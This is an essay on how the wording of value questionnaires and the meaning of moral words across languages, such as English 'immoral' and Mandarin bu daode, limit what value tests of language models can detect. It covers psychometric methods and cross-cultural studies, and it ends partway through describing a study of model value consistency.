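# How moral vocabulary shapes what value tests of language models can detect

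## What a value test is and where words enter it

A value test is any procedure that scores how strongly a person or a language model holds certain values. Psychologists built such tests for people, mostly as questionnaires, and in the past few years researchers have given the same questionnaires, along with newer tests, to language models. Much of this work uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's idea of a value. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty is a value because it can matter at work, at home and in politics, whereas an opinion about one particular tax is an attitude. Under this definition, a value's importance is also relative to that of other values. Almost everyone approves of both kindness and success,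 but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict.

Researchers test language models for values because people now take emotional support and ethical advice from them and let children talk to them. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites these uses and the hope that value scores, which predict human behaviour in many situations, might also predict how models behave. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) adds that developers publish specifications of the values they intend a model to have, and that social scientists use models as stand-ins for human participants.

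A test can detect only the values that its wording covers, and it can go wrong in two ways. Omission occurs when the test has no label for a value and no item (a question, statement, scenario or word to respond to) that covers it, so the value gets no score. Distortion occurs when the test detects a value but its makers classify it under another heading, so the score means something else. Both errors are hard to notice, because omission produces no data and distortion produces data that look fine. The respect that people owe their parents shows how both errors arise.

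### From categories to comparisons

Test makers begin by choosing categories. Schwartz derived ten basic values from the needs of individuals, of social interaction and of groups. In this scheme, respect for parents has no score of its own because Schwartz counts "honoring parents and elders" as one of four markers of conformity, along with politeness, obedience and self-discipline. He defines conformity as restraint of impulses likely to upset others or violate social expectations.

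Whether conformity is the right heading depends on why a person honours their parents. *Chinese students' filial piety beliefs and procrastination in mathematics learning* distinguishes two forms of filial piety, the Confucian ideal of how children should treat their parents. The reciprocal form is attention and care given out of gratitude for one's upbringing. The authoritarian form is suppressing one's own wishes because parents rank higher. Only the authoritarian form looks like restraint. Schwartz makes a similar distinction in *Basic Human Values*, where conformity promotes cooperation to avoid bad outcomes for oneself, while benevolence provides an internal motive. By that criterion, a daughter who nurses her father out of gratitude is acting on benevolence, but the questionnaire counts this as conformity.

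Schwartz has decent evidence that the ten categories leave little out. Local researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the survey might lack. Schwartz's team assigned each one to an existing value beforehand, and the added items correlated with that value's usual items as expected. This is weaker evidence against distortion, because an item about parents can correlate with politeness and obedience and still reflect a second motive that the heading doesn't cover.

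The next step is to write the items, and here the three sources part ways. For respect toward parents they might yield the following:

- A lexicon-driven test collects its values from a vocabulary, either a dictionary or the words a model produces, on the assumption that what matters to speakers ends up as words. Its item could be the bare adjective "dutiful" with a rating scale. A Chinese list could supply *xiao*, for which English needs the phrase "filial piety".
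- A theory-driven test fixes its values before anyone writes an item. Schwartz's ten values are one such set, and the moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) are another. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) has this item under conformity: "Honoring their parents and elders is important to this person."
- An elicited test takes its items or categories from what ordinary people write or from recorded conversations. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, include a Reddit post from a step-parent who made a seven-year-old finish a level of a video game after the boy had said he was done, and who asks whether that was wrong.

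Each wording loses something. The adjective omits the parents and the reason. The portrait mentions the parents, but its heading determines the reason. The Reddit post keeps the circumstances but leaves open whether the quarrel is about a parent's authority, perseverance or kindness. *Value Portrait* used 681 human raters to decide. It tagged a candidate reply to the post with a value if the people who found the reply close to their own thinking also tended to score high on that value. The possible tags were Schwartz's ten values, so the categories came from theory even though the items came from people. This is easy to miss when a test advertises its realistic items.

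An item's wording can also reveal to a model what the item is meant to measure. Song and colleagues gave models an item and the definition of a value, and asked whether the item measured that value. On a 0-to-1 accuracy score (F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms), models averaged 0.69 for the 40 items of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire and 0.09 for the *Value Portrait* material. The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire items to make their targets less obvious. On a personality questionnaire, answers to items for the same trait became much less similar. Answers on the value questionnaire changed in the same direction, but the change was smaller and statistically uncertain.

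Collecting answers brings in more words, those of the response options. A human respondent reads a portrait and ticks one of six boxes from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". For models even the labels matter: Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, recounts an experiment in which changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many moral preferences. Meyer and colleagues treat an answer as the sum of a trait, a bias toward one end of the scale, and noise:

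answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait and b is the bias. The sign k is +1 for an item like "I worry about things" and −1 for its reverse, "I keep my cool". Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both. Half the difference between the answers is 0, so the trait sits at the midpoint of 3. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives a bias of 1. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between 56 models on a personality inventory, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people.

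Their instruments measured personality and risk-taking, so the size of the problem in value tests is still unknown. Schwartz's usual correction subtracts each respondent's average answer from each of their answers, which would remove a bias that shifts every answer equally. But it cannot help with a model that gives every item the same number, as five of the 56 models did.

To score a questionnaire, researchers average the items that they assigned to a value in advance. On the four conformity portraits, a respondent who gives 6 to honouring parents and 2 to each of the others gets the same conformity score, 3, as one who gives 3 to all four. The average hides the first respondent's devotion to their parents. Labels for free text can also group this concern with others. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) places "Be honoring elders" under "Conformity: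 interpersonal", beside "Be polite". A moral dictionary, a list of words sorted into moral categories, can miss the concern altogether, since a sentence about washing a bedridden mother scores nothing if none of its words is on the list.

The last step is to compare scores between models or between languages, where a shared name can mislead. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns of the jingle fallacy, which is treating two things as the same because they share a name. For example, a "conformity" score from a Polish questionnaire and one from a language model's answers in English may have little in common besides the name.

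### The statistics, in small numbers

Most of the evidence about value tests starts from correlations between items. Suppose five people rate "honouring parents" 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rate "being polite" 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. People who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly, and the correlation is 0.8. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means perfect opposition.

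Suppose a test has four items, two about parents and two about rules, and that items correlate at 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 across pairs. Principal component analysis replaces the items with weighted sums, called components, each of which captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Here the first component captures 50 per cent of the variation, and each item has a loading of 0.71, which is its correlation with the component. The second captures another 30 per cent and contrasts the parents items with the rules items. A researcher who keeps both can rotate them, which means turning the axes until each item lines up closely with one of them. The parents items then load 0.89 on one component and 0.11 on the other, and the rules items do the reverse. A researcher who keeps only the first component will find that every item loads well on it and report a single broad value, perhaps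 named conformity. The choice of how many components to keep can therefore also distort the results.

Factor analysis is similar but assumes that hidden causes, called factors, produce whatever the items share. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor and then checks how well the data fit that grouping.

Cronbach's alpha measures how well the items of a scale hang together. In its simplest form it depends on the number of items, n, and their average correlation, r:

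alpha = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The four items above have an average correlation of 0.33, which gives an alpha of 0.67. Adding two more items of each kind with the same pattern of correlations raises alpha to 0.83, although the scale still mixes two things. Established human instruments commonly reach 0.70 to 0.90, according to Lin's review. Short scales for broad values often fall below that. Among Israeli students, Schwartz reports 0.48 for the conformity portraits and 0.37 for tradition. With models, a high alpha is more suspicious than a low one. Meyer and colleagues found values of 0.85 to 0.96 on scales where all or nearly all items pointed the same way, but this apparent coherence came from the models' steady preference for one end of the response scale. On scales that balanced forward and reversed items, consistency fell to around zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task.

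Two indices summarise how well a confirmatory model fits. Both use chi-square, which measures the gap between the relations observed among the items and those the model implies. They are based on how far chi-square exceeds the model's degrees of freedom, which is roughly the chi-square that chance alone would produce. If a model has a chi-square of 180 with 100 degrees of freedom, its excess is 80. If a baseline model in which no items are related has an excess of 1,000, the comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 − 80/1,000 = 0.92. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) adjusts the excess for degrees of freedom and sample size, so with 401 respondents it is √(80 / (100 × 400)), or about 0.045. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators* applies the usual thresholds, a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08. Neither index can reveal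 that a value was omitted, because both describe only the items in the test.

Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups or languages. Researchers check it in three stages, which *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* describes for a Polish and an American sample. Configural invariance requires the same factors with the same items. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings and lets researchers compare correlations between groups. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts and lets them compare averages. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that an intercept is the expected answer to an item from someone who is average on the factor. If an English item speaks of honouring parents and its translation sounds more like obeying them, equally conformist groups might average 4 on the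 English item and 3 on the translation. That difference alone would lower the second group's score on a four-item scale by 0.25.

At each stage the researcher checks whether the added constraint worsens the fit. *An assessment tool for the international healthy eating report card* sets the tolerable change at no more than 0.010 in CFI and 0.015 in RMSEA. Models often fail at the scalar stage. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* compared Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. Requiring equal loadings changed the CFI by no more than 0.007, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it by 0.023 to 0.061, so correlations could be compared across the two languages but averages could not.

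Researchers disagree about how strict a standard of invariance to require. Lin's workflow requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer categories, before comparing the average scores of people and models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites researchers who find strict invariance too restrictive, including Christian Welzel, who created the index of emancipative values that the benchmark uses. It also cites an analysis showing that this index lacks invariance across countries, apart from its pro-choice component. The case for strictness is stronger whenever the claim is that one group holds a value more strongly than another, because unequal intercepts can produce the same difference in scores.

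### Three kinds of validity

A test can give reliable scores and still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also ask for evidence of validity. Content validity concerns whether the items sample the whole domain, and a test can fall short by leaving part of it out. Lin's review gives the example of a study of moral reasoning that uses only trolley problems, the dilemmas about diverting a runaway tram, and so never covers care or virtue. Schwartz reports that Milton Rokeach's list of 36 values, which is older and much used, lacked tradition and power.

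Structural validity is how well the correlations among answers match the categories the test is meant to measure. Schwartz's theory can be tested this way because it arranges its ten values in a circle, with compatible motives side by side and opposed ones across from each other.

Predictive validity is how well scores forecast something outside the test. Schwartz had 90 participants in Israel fill in a value survey and then divide money with an unnamed member of their group. Cooperation correlated at 0.38 with benevolence, −0.37 with power and 0.01 with conformity. Among those high on benevolence and low on power, 87 per cent cooperated, at least twice the share in any other group. Misfiling an item can therefore weaken a test's predictive validity. If an item about caring for one's parents is placed under conformity instead of benevolence, it adds to a score that was unrelated to cooperation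 in this game, when it might have improved one that was related.

There is less evidence of this kind for models, and it is less encouraging. Song and colleagues ranked the ten values for each of eight open models, once by the model's questionnaire answers and once by the probabilities it assigned to ready-made replies to real users' questions. The two rankings correlated at about 0.3 on average, while two versions of the questionnaire correlated at 0.74. That gap is wide, though ready-made replies are only a proxy for the replies a model would write itself. In people, the questionnaire did help predict which of the same replies they would recognise as close to their own thinking.

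### A culture's own categories and common ones

The choice of categories reflects an older question in cross-cultural psychology about whether to study a culture in its own terms (an emic approach) or apply the same categories to every culture (an etic approach). Common categories let researchers compare cultures but can distort how each one is described. Using each culture's own categories helps prevent this distortion but leaves no shared scale for comparison.

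Researchers have given filial piety both treatments. When they treated it as a single construct, their results conflicted. Some linked it to neuroticism and low creativity, others to family cohesion. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* describes how psychologists in Chinese societies then drew categories from their own history. Before 221 BCE the ideal centred on mutual affection between parent and child; from the Han to the Qing dynasties it stressed hierarchy in the family. These two versions of the ideal became the reciprocal and authoritarian factors. Separating them eased the conflict, because reciprocal piety is associated with good outcomes and authoritarian piety with bad ones. *A Measurement Invariance Investigation of the Polish Version* describes filial piety as now a universal construct and lists Korea, Vietnam, the United States and Poland among the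 places where researchers have found it. A common category can evidently start from a Chinese word as well as from a Western theory. However, finding the same two factors in Poland is only configural evidence, and comparing how filial Polish and Chinese respondents are would also require equal intercepts.

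## What the word "moral" covers in different languages

Many value tests describe an act and ask whether it is immoral, or how morally wrong it is. To use such a test in a second language, a translator has to find a word for "immoral", and the answers then depend on which acts speakers apply that word to. This can happen even when the word appears in none of the test's categories.

The usual Mandarin translation of "immoral" is *bu daode*, the negation of *daode* (morality). In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) checked this translation with 47 Chinese students at a university in Hong Kong who also knew English. Sixteen translated "immoral" unaided, and 15 of them wrote *bu daode*. The other 31 chose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all of them picked *bu daode*. Although *bu daode* is the right word by the ordinary standards of translation,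 Chinese respondents apply it to quite different acts from those Western respondents call "immoral".

### Spitting and killing

In their first study, Buchtel and colleagues asked 609 students in five cities to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". The students gave 1,259 usable examples, which the researchers sorted into 46 categories. In Vancouver, 18 per cent of the examples were stealing, 11 per cent were harming others and 8 per cent were killing, and the results in Melbourne were similar. Chinese students almost never mentioned killing. In Shanghai, the most common examples were littering (8 per cent) and spitting in the street (7 per cent), and another 5 per cent were failing to give up a seat on the bus. In Beijing, unfilial behaviour was among the most common examples.

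People may simply list what they see every day, and few students see a murder. The second study dealt with this by giving everyone the same 26 acts. Its 480 students, in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Beijing, called each act "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". These are the percentages who chose "immoral" for some of the acts:

| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
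|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting in the street | 11 | 42 | 70 |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16 | 35 | 75 |
| Disrespecting one's parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Casual sex with many people | 17 | 76 | 64 |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |

Western and Beijing students differed by 26 percentage points on the average act. The 58 per cent of Beijing students who did not call killing immoral all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word".

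In the third study, the researchers looked for what separates "immoral" acts from acts that are merely wrong. They had 443 participants, 128 American and the rest from mainland China, sort the same 26 acts and then rate how harmful and how uncivilised each was on six-point scales. For each participant, the researchers took the average harmfulness of the acts that person had called immoral and subtracted the average for the acts they had called wrong but not immoral. They did the same with incivility. Among Americans, the gap was 1.65 points on harmfulness and 0.69 on incivility. Among Chinese participants, it was 0.36 on harmfulness and 0.84 on incivility.

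Averages for each act show the same pattern. The share of Chinese participants who called an act immoral correlated at 0.83 with its incivility rating and at only 0.27 with its harmfulness rating. Among Americans, the correlations were 0.75 with incivility and 0.92 with harmfulness. The two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful. Their harmfulness ratings correlated at 0.80, and their ratings for killing were nearly the same (5.86 out of 6 in China, 5.97 in the United States).

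The incivility ratings are harder to interpret because the two countries' ratings correlated at just 0.14. Americans rated killing 5.02 for incivility, while Chinese participants rated it 3.95. Perhaps "uncivilised" suggests savagery to Americans, while its Chinese counterpart suggests bad manners. If so, the scale meant to explain the difference between *bu daode* and "immoral" also has a translation problem.

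### "Immoral" and "uncultured"

In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) asked nearly 350 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania to list at least five behaviours. About half the people in each country listed immoral behaviours, and the rest listed uncultured ones (*bu wenming* in Chinese).

Americans gave very different answers to the two questions. Under "immoral", 82 per cent listed killing and 78 per cent stealing, while the most common answers under "uncultured" were swearing and farting. Stealing was the only act in the top ten of both lists. The two top tens shared three acts in Lithuania and seven in China, where being loud in public, littering and spitting were the top three on both lists. Only one of the 57 people who listed *bu daode* behaviours mentioned killing.

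Since the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues have distinguished moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventions, such as a school dress code. For Americans and Lithuanians, "immoral" and "uncultured" roughly match this distinction, but for Chinese speakers *bu daode* and *bu wenming* do not. A researcher who uses those two words to translate "Is this immoral, or just bad manners?" therefore asks Chinese respondents to choose between near-synonyms.

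Dranseika and colleagues also looked for a better translation. They asked 52 people about *bu lunli*, which is built on a word for the proper order of human relationships. Respondents often listed insults, fights, adultery and unfilial conduct, but only two of the top ten answers matched the American list for "immoral". The closest match came from *bu hefa*, which means "illegal". Of 58 respondents, 88 per cent listed stealing, 40 per cent rape and 33 per cent killing, and four of the top ten answers were also in the American top ten. But a test maker wouldn't translate "immoral" as "illegal". Mandarin seems to split what English speakers call "immoral" among three words.

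### How *daode* came to mean "morality"

Nineteenth-century translators chose to pair the ancient Chinese word *daode* with "morality", and dictionaries still do. *Dao* means a road or way, and *de*, usually translated as "virtue" or "power", once meant the influence one person has on another without force. Early Confucian writers connected both with refined conduct and with *li*, a term that covers ritual, etiquette and morals.

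Chen, in *The Formation of Modern Ethics in China and Japan*, traces the modern meaning of *daode* to Japan, where scholars needed words for Western philosophy and found them in the Chinese classics. An 1867 dictionary by J. C. Hepburn translated "ethics" as the study of *dōtoku*, the Japanese reading of the characters for *daode*. In 1881 the philosopher Inoue Tetsujirō chose a different word for "ethics", based on the characters for *lunli*, and an 1882 dictionary gave *dōtoku* for "morals". Chinese scholars, who had never distinguished the two words before, brought both back to China around the turn of the century, and the old meanings survived alongside the new ones. This history would help explain why *daode* still covers manners.

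Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, reports that Mongolian had no equivalent of "morality" until the start of the Soviet era, when someone coined *yos surtakhuun* to translate it. *Yos* means custom, rule or the proper way of doing things. When 49 Mongolians, most of them students, listed behaviours that violate *yos surtakhuun*, a third named disrespect, 16 per cent named lying and two people named killing. Disrespect barely appears in the American and Chinese lists, so the Mongolian term does not match the Chinese *bu daode* either.

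### Different concerns or different words

These results could mean that Chinese and Western respondents care about different things, or that they care about much the same things but call different ones "immoral". Lists of immoral acts can't settle the matter, because they show only how people use the word. The 26-act questionnaire can't settle it either, since a respondent who thinks murder is too grave for the word "immoral" will choose "immoral isn't the best word" and look unconcerned.

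Buchtel and colleagues cite Hong Kong as evidence that the word alone doesn't explain people's answers. Students there read the same Chinese question as students on the mainland, yet the frequencies of their answers correlated at 0.58 with Melbourne's and only 0.15 with Shanghai's. The characters alone therefore don't determine the answers. But people in a bilingual city may have come to use *bu daode* much as English speakers use "immoral", so the result doesn't show that their concerns differ from those of people in Shanghai.

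A better test leaves the word out. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) gave 566 people at a university in Shenyang short descriptions of acts and never used *daode*. Each participant read three acts of one kind and answered three questions about each:

- whether it was wrong;
- whether it would still be wrong if their society and the people they respect saw nothing wrong with it;
- whether it would still be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it.

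The researchers counted three yeses as a strong conviction. Of the participants, 95 per cent had a strong conviction about chuckling at a disabled person, 91 per cent about killing a squirrel, 87 per cent about spitting, 72 per cent about cheating in an exam and 68 per cent about failing to visit one's parents. Only 5 per cent had one about wearing revealing clothes, and 4 per cent about not having children.

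So Chinese participants condemned harm as firmly as anything else when the question left out the word for "immoral". This suggests that the low figure for killing in Beijing was mostly due to that word. The researchers did not ask about killing a person, but participants in every country condemned killing a squirrel, and they are unlikely to judge murder less harshly.

The breadth of *bu daode* does not fully explain the high figure for spitting in Beijing, because the figure did not drop once the word was gone. The Shenyang study had no Western participants, but the same three researchers later compared Chinese, American and Lithuanian respondents in *Moralization East and West* (2022). They again asked whether acts would remain wrong whatever authorities thought and wherever the acts took place. The Chinese respondents were slightly stricter than the others about the standard moral domains,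 which include harm, but only the Chinese respondents strongly condemned uncultured behaviour. The gap over killing is therefore largely due to vocabulary, while the gap over spitting reflects a real difference in concern.

Schein and Gray would dispute that the second concern is separate from harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, they argue that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm, and that an act seems more immoral the more harmful it looks. When they asked 100 people recruited online to name a morally wrong act, more than 90 per cent of the answers were things like murder, theft and abuse. But those answers depend on what "morally wrong" brings to mind in English, a weakness that Buchtel's studies exposed. The ratings of spitting from Shenyang partly support Schein and Gray's view, since people there gave it 4.59 out of 7 for causing suffering. But they gave it 6.48 for being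 uncultured, and across all the acts in the study, ratings of both harm and unculturedness helped predict strong convictions, with unculturedness the better predictor. Schein and Gray also hold that people see more harm in an act once they have condemned it, so the middling harm rating for spitting can't show whether the perceived harm or the condemnation came first.

Mongolia is a second case in which people's moral vocabulary does not match their moral concerns. Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, in *Are there different moral domains?* (2016), used a similar task there and found that Mongolians moralised acts in all five domains of Moral Foundations Theory, from harm to purity, which few would have guessed from lists dominated by disrespect. This finding also casts doubt on the assumption behind lexicon-driven tests, that people's moral concerns show up in their vocabulary. The philosopher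 Edouard Machery relies on a similar assumption when he argues that a universal distinction between moral and other norms should have a word in every language. The missing words may count against a universal distinction, but they are poor evidence that speakers lack the concerns.

### Asking a model about spitting

Suppose a researcher asks a language model 100 times in English whether spitting in the street is immoral, and 100 times in Mandarin whether it is *bu daode*. Suppose the model answers yes 11 times in English and 70 times in Mandarin, the same proportions as the students.

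A bilingual person with a single set of views could give the same answers as the model. They might find spitting disgusting and rude, and know that *bu daode* is a normal word for rude behaviour while "immoral" is not. The answers therefore don't show that the model has stricter values in Mandarin or that its values are unstable, since knowing a language includes using its words as its speakers do.

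The error grows when researchers combine answers into one score. A score for concern about harm might average the answers on four acts: killing, stealing, hurting someone on purpose and harming someone for gain. If the model matched the Western students in English and the Beijing students in Mandarin, it would average 81 per cent in English and 54 per cent in Mandarin. Researchers might wrongly conclude that the model cares less about harm in Mandarin. The averages aren't comparable, because the items have different intercepts in the two languages.

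Matching answers can mislead as well. A model that says yes 11 times in both languages may be treating *bu daode* as if it meant "immoral", a usage that most of the Beijing students would find strange. A developer who trained the model to answer this question the same way in both languages would make its Mandarin worse and learn nothing about its values.

The researcher could ask the model the three Shenyang questions in both languages. If the answers about killing now agree, the earlier difference came from the word. If the answers about spitting still differ, the model may be reproducing a real difference between Chinese and American attitudes, or the language of the prompt may be changing its answers in some other way.

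### What other wordings cost

Dropping the word "moral" has drawbacks. The Shenyang method needs three questions for every act, and the result depends on how many of them the researcher counts. Only 48 per cent of participants had a strong conviction about being loud on a bus, but 76 per cent said it was wrong whatever their own society thought. The questions also pick up convictions about things that few English speakers would call moral issues. For example, 82 per cent had a strong conviction about people who don't wash their hands after using the toilet. Because the answers are yes or no, nearly everyone gives the same ones about serious harm, which is partly why the researchers could not analyse each act separately.

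A test can instead name the concern directly and ask whether an act causes suffering or is unfair. Ratings of harm seem to translate well, since they correlated at 0.80 between the United States and China, but ratings of incivility correlated at only 0.14, so each such word needs its own check. This approach also finds only the concerns that the test maker thought to name, so a questionnaire about harm and fairness would have missed most of what Chinese respondents mean by *bu daode*.

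Researchers could instead ask about *bu daode*, *bu lunli* and *bu hefa* separately. That would describe Chinese judgments more accurately, but it would leave no single score to compare with an English one. The easiest option is to keep the word "immoral" and compare models only within one language, which is enough for many purposes.

Test makers shouldn't rely on bilingual speakers to approve their wording. All but one of Buchtel's 47 bilinguals endorsed the exact wording that later produced a 59-point gap over spitting. Berniūnas also advises researchers not to trust dictionaries. A better check is to ask people in each language to list examples of the word. This doesn't take many people, as Dranseika and colleagues had between 49 and 65 for each word.

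## Items written from a theory

Schwartz's questionnaires avoid the trouble with the word "immoral" because their items are about what is important to a person and never use the word. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, used in hundreds of studies, does rely on the language of right and wrong. In both cases, researchers used a theory to decide which concerns matter before writing any items, so a concern missing from the theory is unlikely to appear in the test.

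### Schwartz's circle of motives

Milton Rokeach assembled his 36 values without a theory. He gathered candidates from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, then kept the ones that overlapped least. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, started from the problems every society has to solve. Groups struggle to survive if their members act on every impulse that might hurt others, so people make restraint a conscious goal, which he calls conformity. Self-direction comes from an individual's need for mastery and for autonomy in dealing with others. Schwartz derived the other eight values in the same way.

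The theory also predicts how the values relate to each other. Someone pursuing personal success will often neglect people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Keeping up inherited customs leaves less room for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Other pairs support each other. Benevolence and conformity, for example, both call for behaviour that one's close group approves of. These relations arrange the values in a circle, in the order power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, which is next to power. Tradition sits behind conformity in the same wedge because both put other people's expectations before the self. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, divided into ten values for convenience.

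Schwartz's original survey lists 56 single values, 30 as nouns and 26 as adjectives, each with a short explanation. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) to −1 (opposed to their values). He chose ratings over rankings partly because ratings allow longer lists and let people reject a value outright. But people use rating scales differently, so he had respondents pick their most and least important values before rating the rest. His later questionnaires use portraits of people instead. A benevolence portrait, for example, describes someone who thinks it is important to look after the people close to them.

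To test the circle, Schwartz surveyed 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries between 1988 and 1993. Most were schoolteachers or university students. For each sample, a computer placed values with similar patterns of correlations close together on a map, and judges looked for a separate region for each of the ten values. All ten had their own region in 29 per cent of the samples. In 84 per cent, each value had either its own region or one shared with a predicted neighbour. Schwartz also counted how many swaps of adjacent regions it would take to turn each map into the predicted circle. The median was 1.7, and all but one sample needed significantly fewer swaps than a random order would. The fit was better in Western samples than in those from the Far East and South America, and it also varied within countries. Among Chinese teachers, the count ranged from 1.5 in one sample to 6 in Hebei.

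This is good evidence for the broad layout and weaker evidence for the exact boundaries. The judges drew the boundaries after seeing each map, and a region counted if at least 70 per cent of its values were ones Schwartz had linked to that type in advance. But the method could also show that his predictions were wrong. He dropped spirituality, which he had proposed as a possible eleventh value, because it formed a region in only 42 per cent of samples even under a looser criterion. He also moved tradition behind conformity because the data contradicted his earlier version.

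Evidence of a missing value was rarer. Four of the values that local researchers added, all concerning good citizenship, formed a new region among Polish teachers but fell inside the security region among Polish students. Schwartz concluded that the theory probably omits no major motive. Boele De Raad, a psychologist who collects values from dictionaries, disputed this.

The filial piety item, "Honoring parents and elders", fell in the conformity region of the maps in 93 per cent of samples and in a neighbouring region in another 6 per cent. Conformity is therefore a reasonable heading for the item on average, though the maps can't show whether people honour their parents out of gratitude or obedience.

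### The moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory began in 2004, when Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph reviewed research in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, lists five criteria a concern must meet to count as a foundation. People must commonly invoke it when judging others, react to it automatically and emotionally, and do so in many cultures. There must also be evidence that humans are born prepared for it, and an evolutionary account of why. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that have supplied most of psychology's participants.

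The original questionnaire has 30 items in two formats. In one half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others (fairness). In the other half, they rate how much they agree with moral judgments, such as that people should avoid disgusting acts even when nobody gets hurt (purity, the questionnaire's name for sanctity). The relevance half has a milder version of the translation problem with "immoral", since respondents have to consult their own idea of what "right or wrong" covers.

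The theory predicts five separate factors, one for each foundation, and sorts the foundations into two families. Care and fairness are "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. The theory has no equivalent of Schwartz's circle, so it makes fewer predictions about how the foundations relate to each other.

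In the original English-language data, a five-factor model fitted better than models with one or two factors, and independent studies in several countries found the same. However, Atari and colleagues report that the fit in all these studies was well below the usual thresholds, so even the five-factor model described the answers poorly.

Studies across many societies disagree about whether the five-factor model holds. Dogruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, tested the short form in 30 societies and found five factors in both WEIRD and other cultures. But the items' loadings differed between the two groups, so the result supports configural but not metric invariance. Atari and colleagues cite another test of the short form, in 27 countries, as evidence against the five-factor model. Neither result justifies ranking countries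 by their average scores.

The number of factors found can depend on the statistical method, as research in Turkey shows. In *An investigation of moral foundations theory in Turkey using different measures*, Yalçındağ, Özkan and colleagues (2019) gave three independent translations of the questionnaire to a total of 1,432 people. Confirmatory analysis favoured five factors, as in an earlier Turkish study, although the fit was low. Exploratory analysis, which derives the grouping from the correlations, produced three factors that did not match the individualizing and binding families. A researcher who ran only the confirmatory analysis could report that the theory held up in Turkey.

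Some of the gap between the two theories' records probably reflects how strictly each was tested, so the gap alone doesn't show that Schwartz's theory is much better. His maps allow neighbouring values to mix, whereas the confirmatory models penalise every item that departs from its assigned factor.

### The 2023 revision

The revised questionnaire by Atari and colleagues changes the theory's categories as well as its items. Critics had complained that the theory ignored concern about inequality and that "fairness" covered two ideas, equality (everyone gets the same share or the same say) and proportionality (people get what their effort or merit has earned). Someone can care about both or neither, so people who would divide a bonus in opposite ways can get the same fairness score. The revision replaces fairness with equality and proportionality and keeps the other four foundations, which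 makes six.

Psychologists had traditionally used "equity" for rewards in proportion to contribution, but the word has come to mean equal outcomes between groups. Atari and colleagues chose "proportionality" as the new label to avoid the confusion.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* presents a questionnaire whose items were written from the top down. According to its supplement, the team reviewed the literature and then drafted items for each of the six foundations. They administered the items in local languages in 25 populations. The main validation study covered 3,902 people in 19 of them, and the team concluded that the questionnaire was reliable and valid across these cultures. Their methods included alignment, which tolerates some differences in loadings and intercepts. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes their caveat that the respondents were educated enough to complete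 a survey online.

Even if the six foundations fit the data well, they could be incomplete. None of them is about public manners, which are central to *bu daode*. A Shanghai respondent appalled by spitting could perhaps express this through the purity items, which cover disgust, but the response would then be scored as purity.

### Models and the human pattern

Researchers have given both kinds of questionnaire to language models, including foundations questionnaires in several languages. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) looked for Schwartz's circle in the answers of six models. They used the 57-item portrait questionnaire, which has three items for each of the nineteen values in Schwartz's refined theory, and ran it 300 times with each prompt. The basic prompt asked how much each portrait was like the model. Other prompts gave the model a name, a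 demographic profile or a short biography. A "value anchor" prompt told it to answer as a person who holds one particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws.

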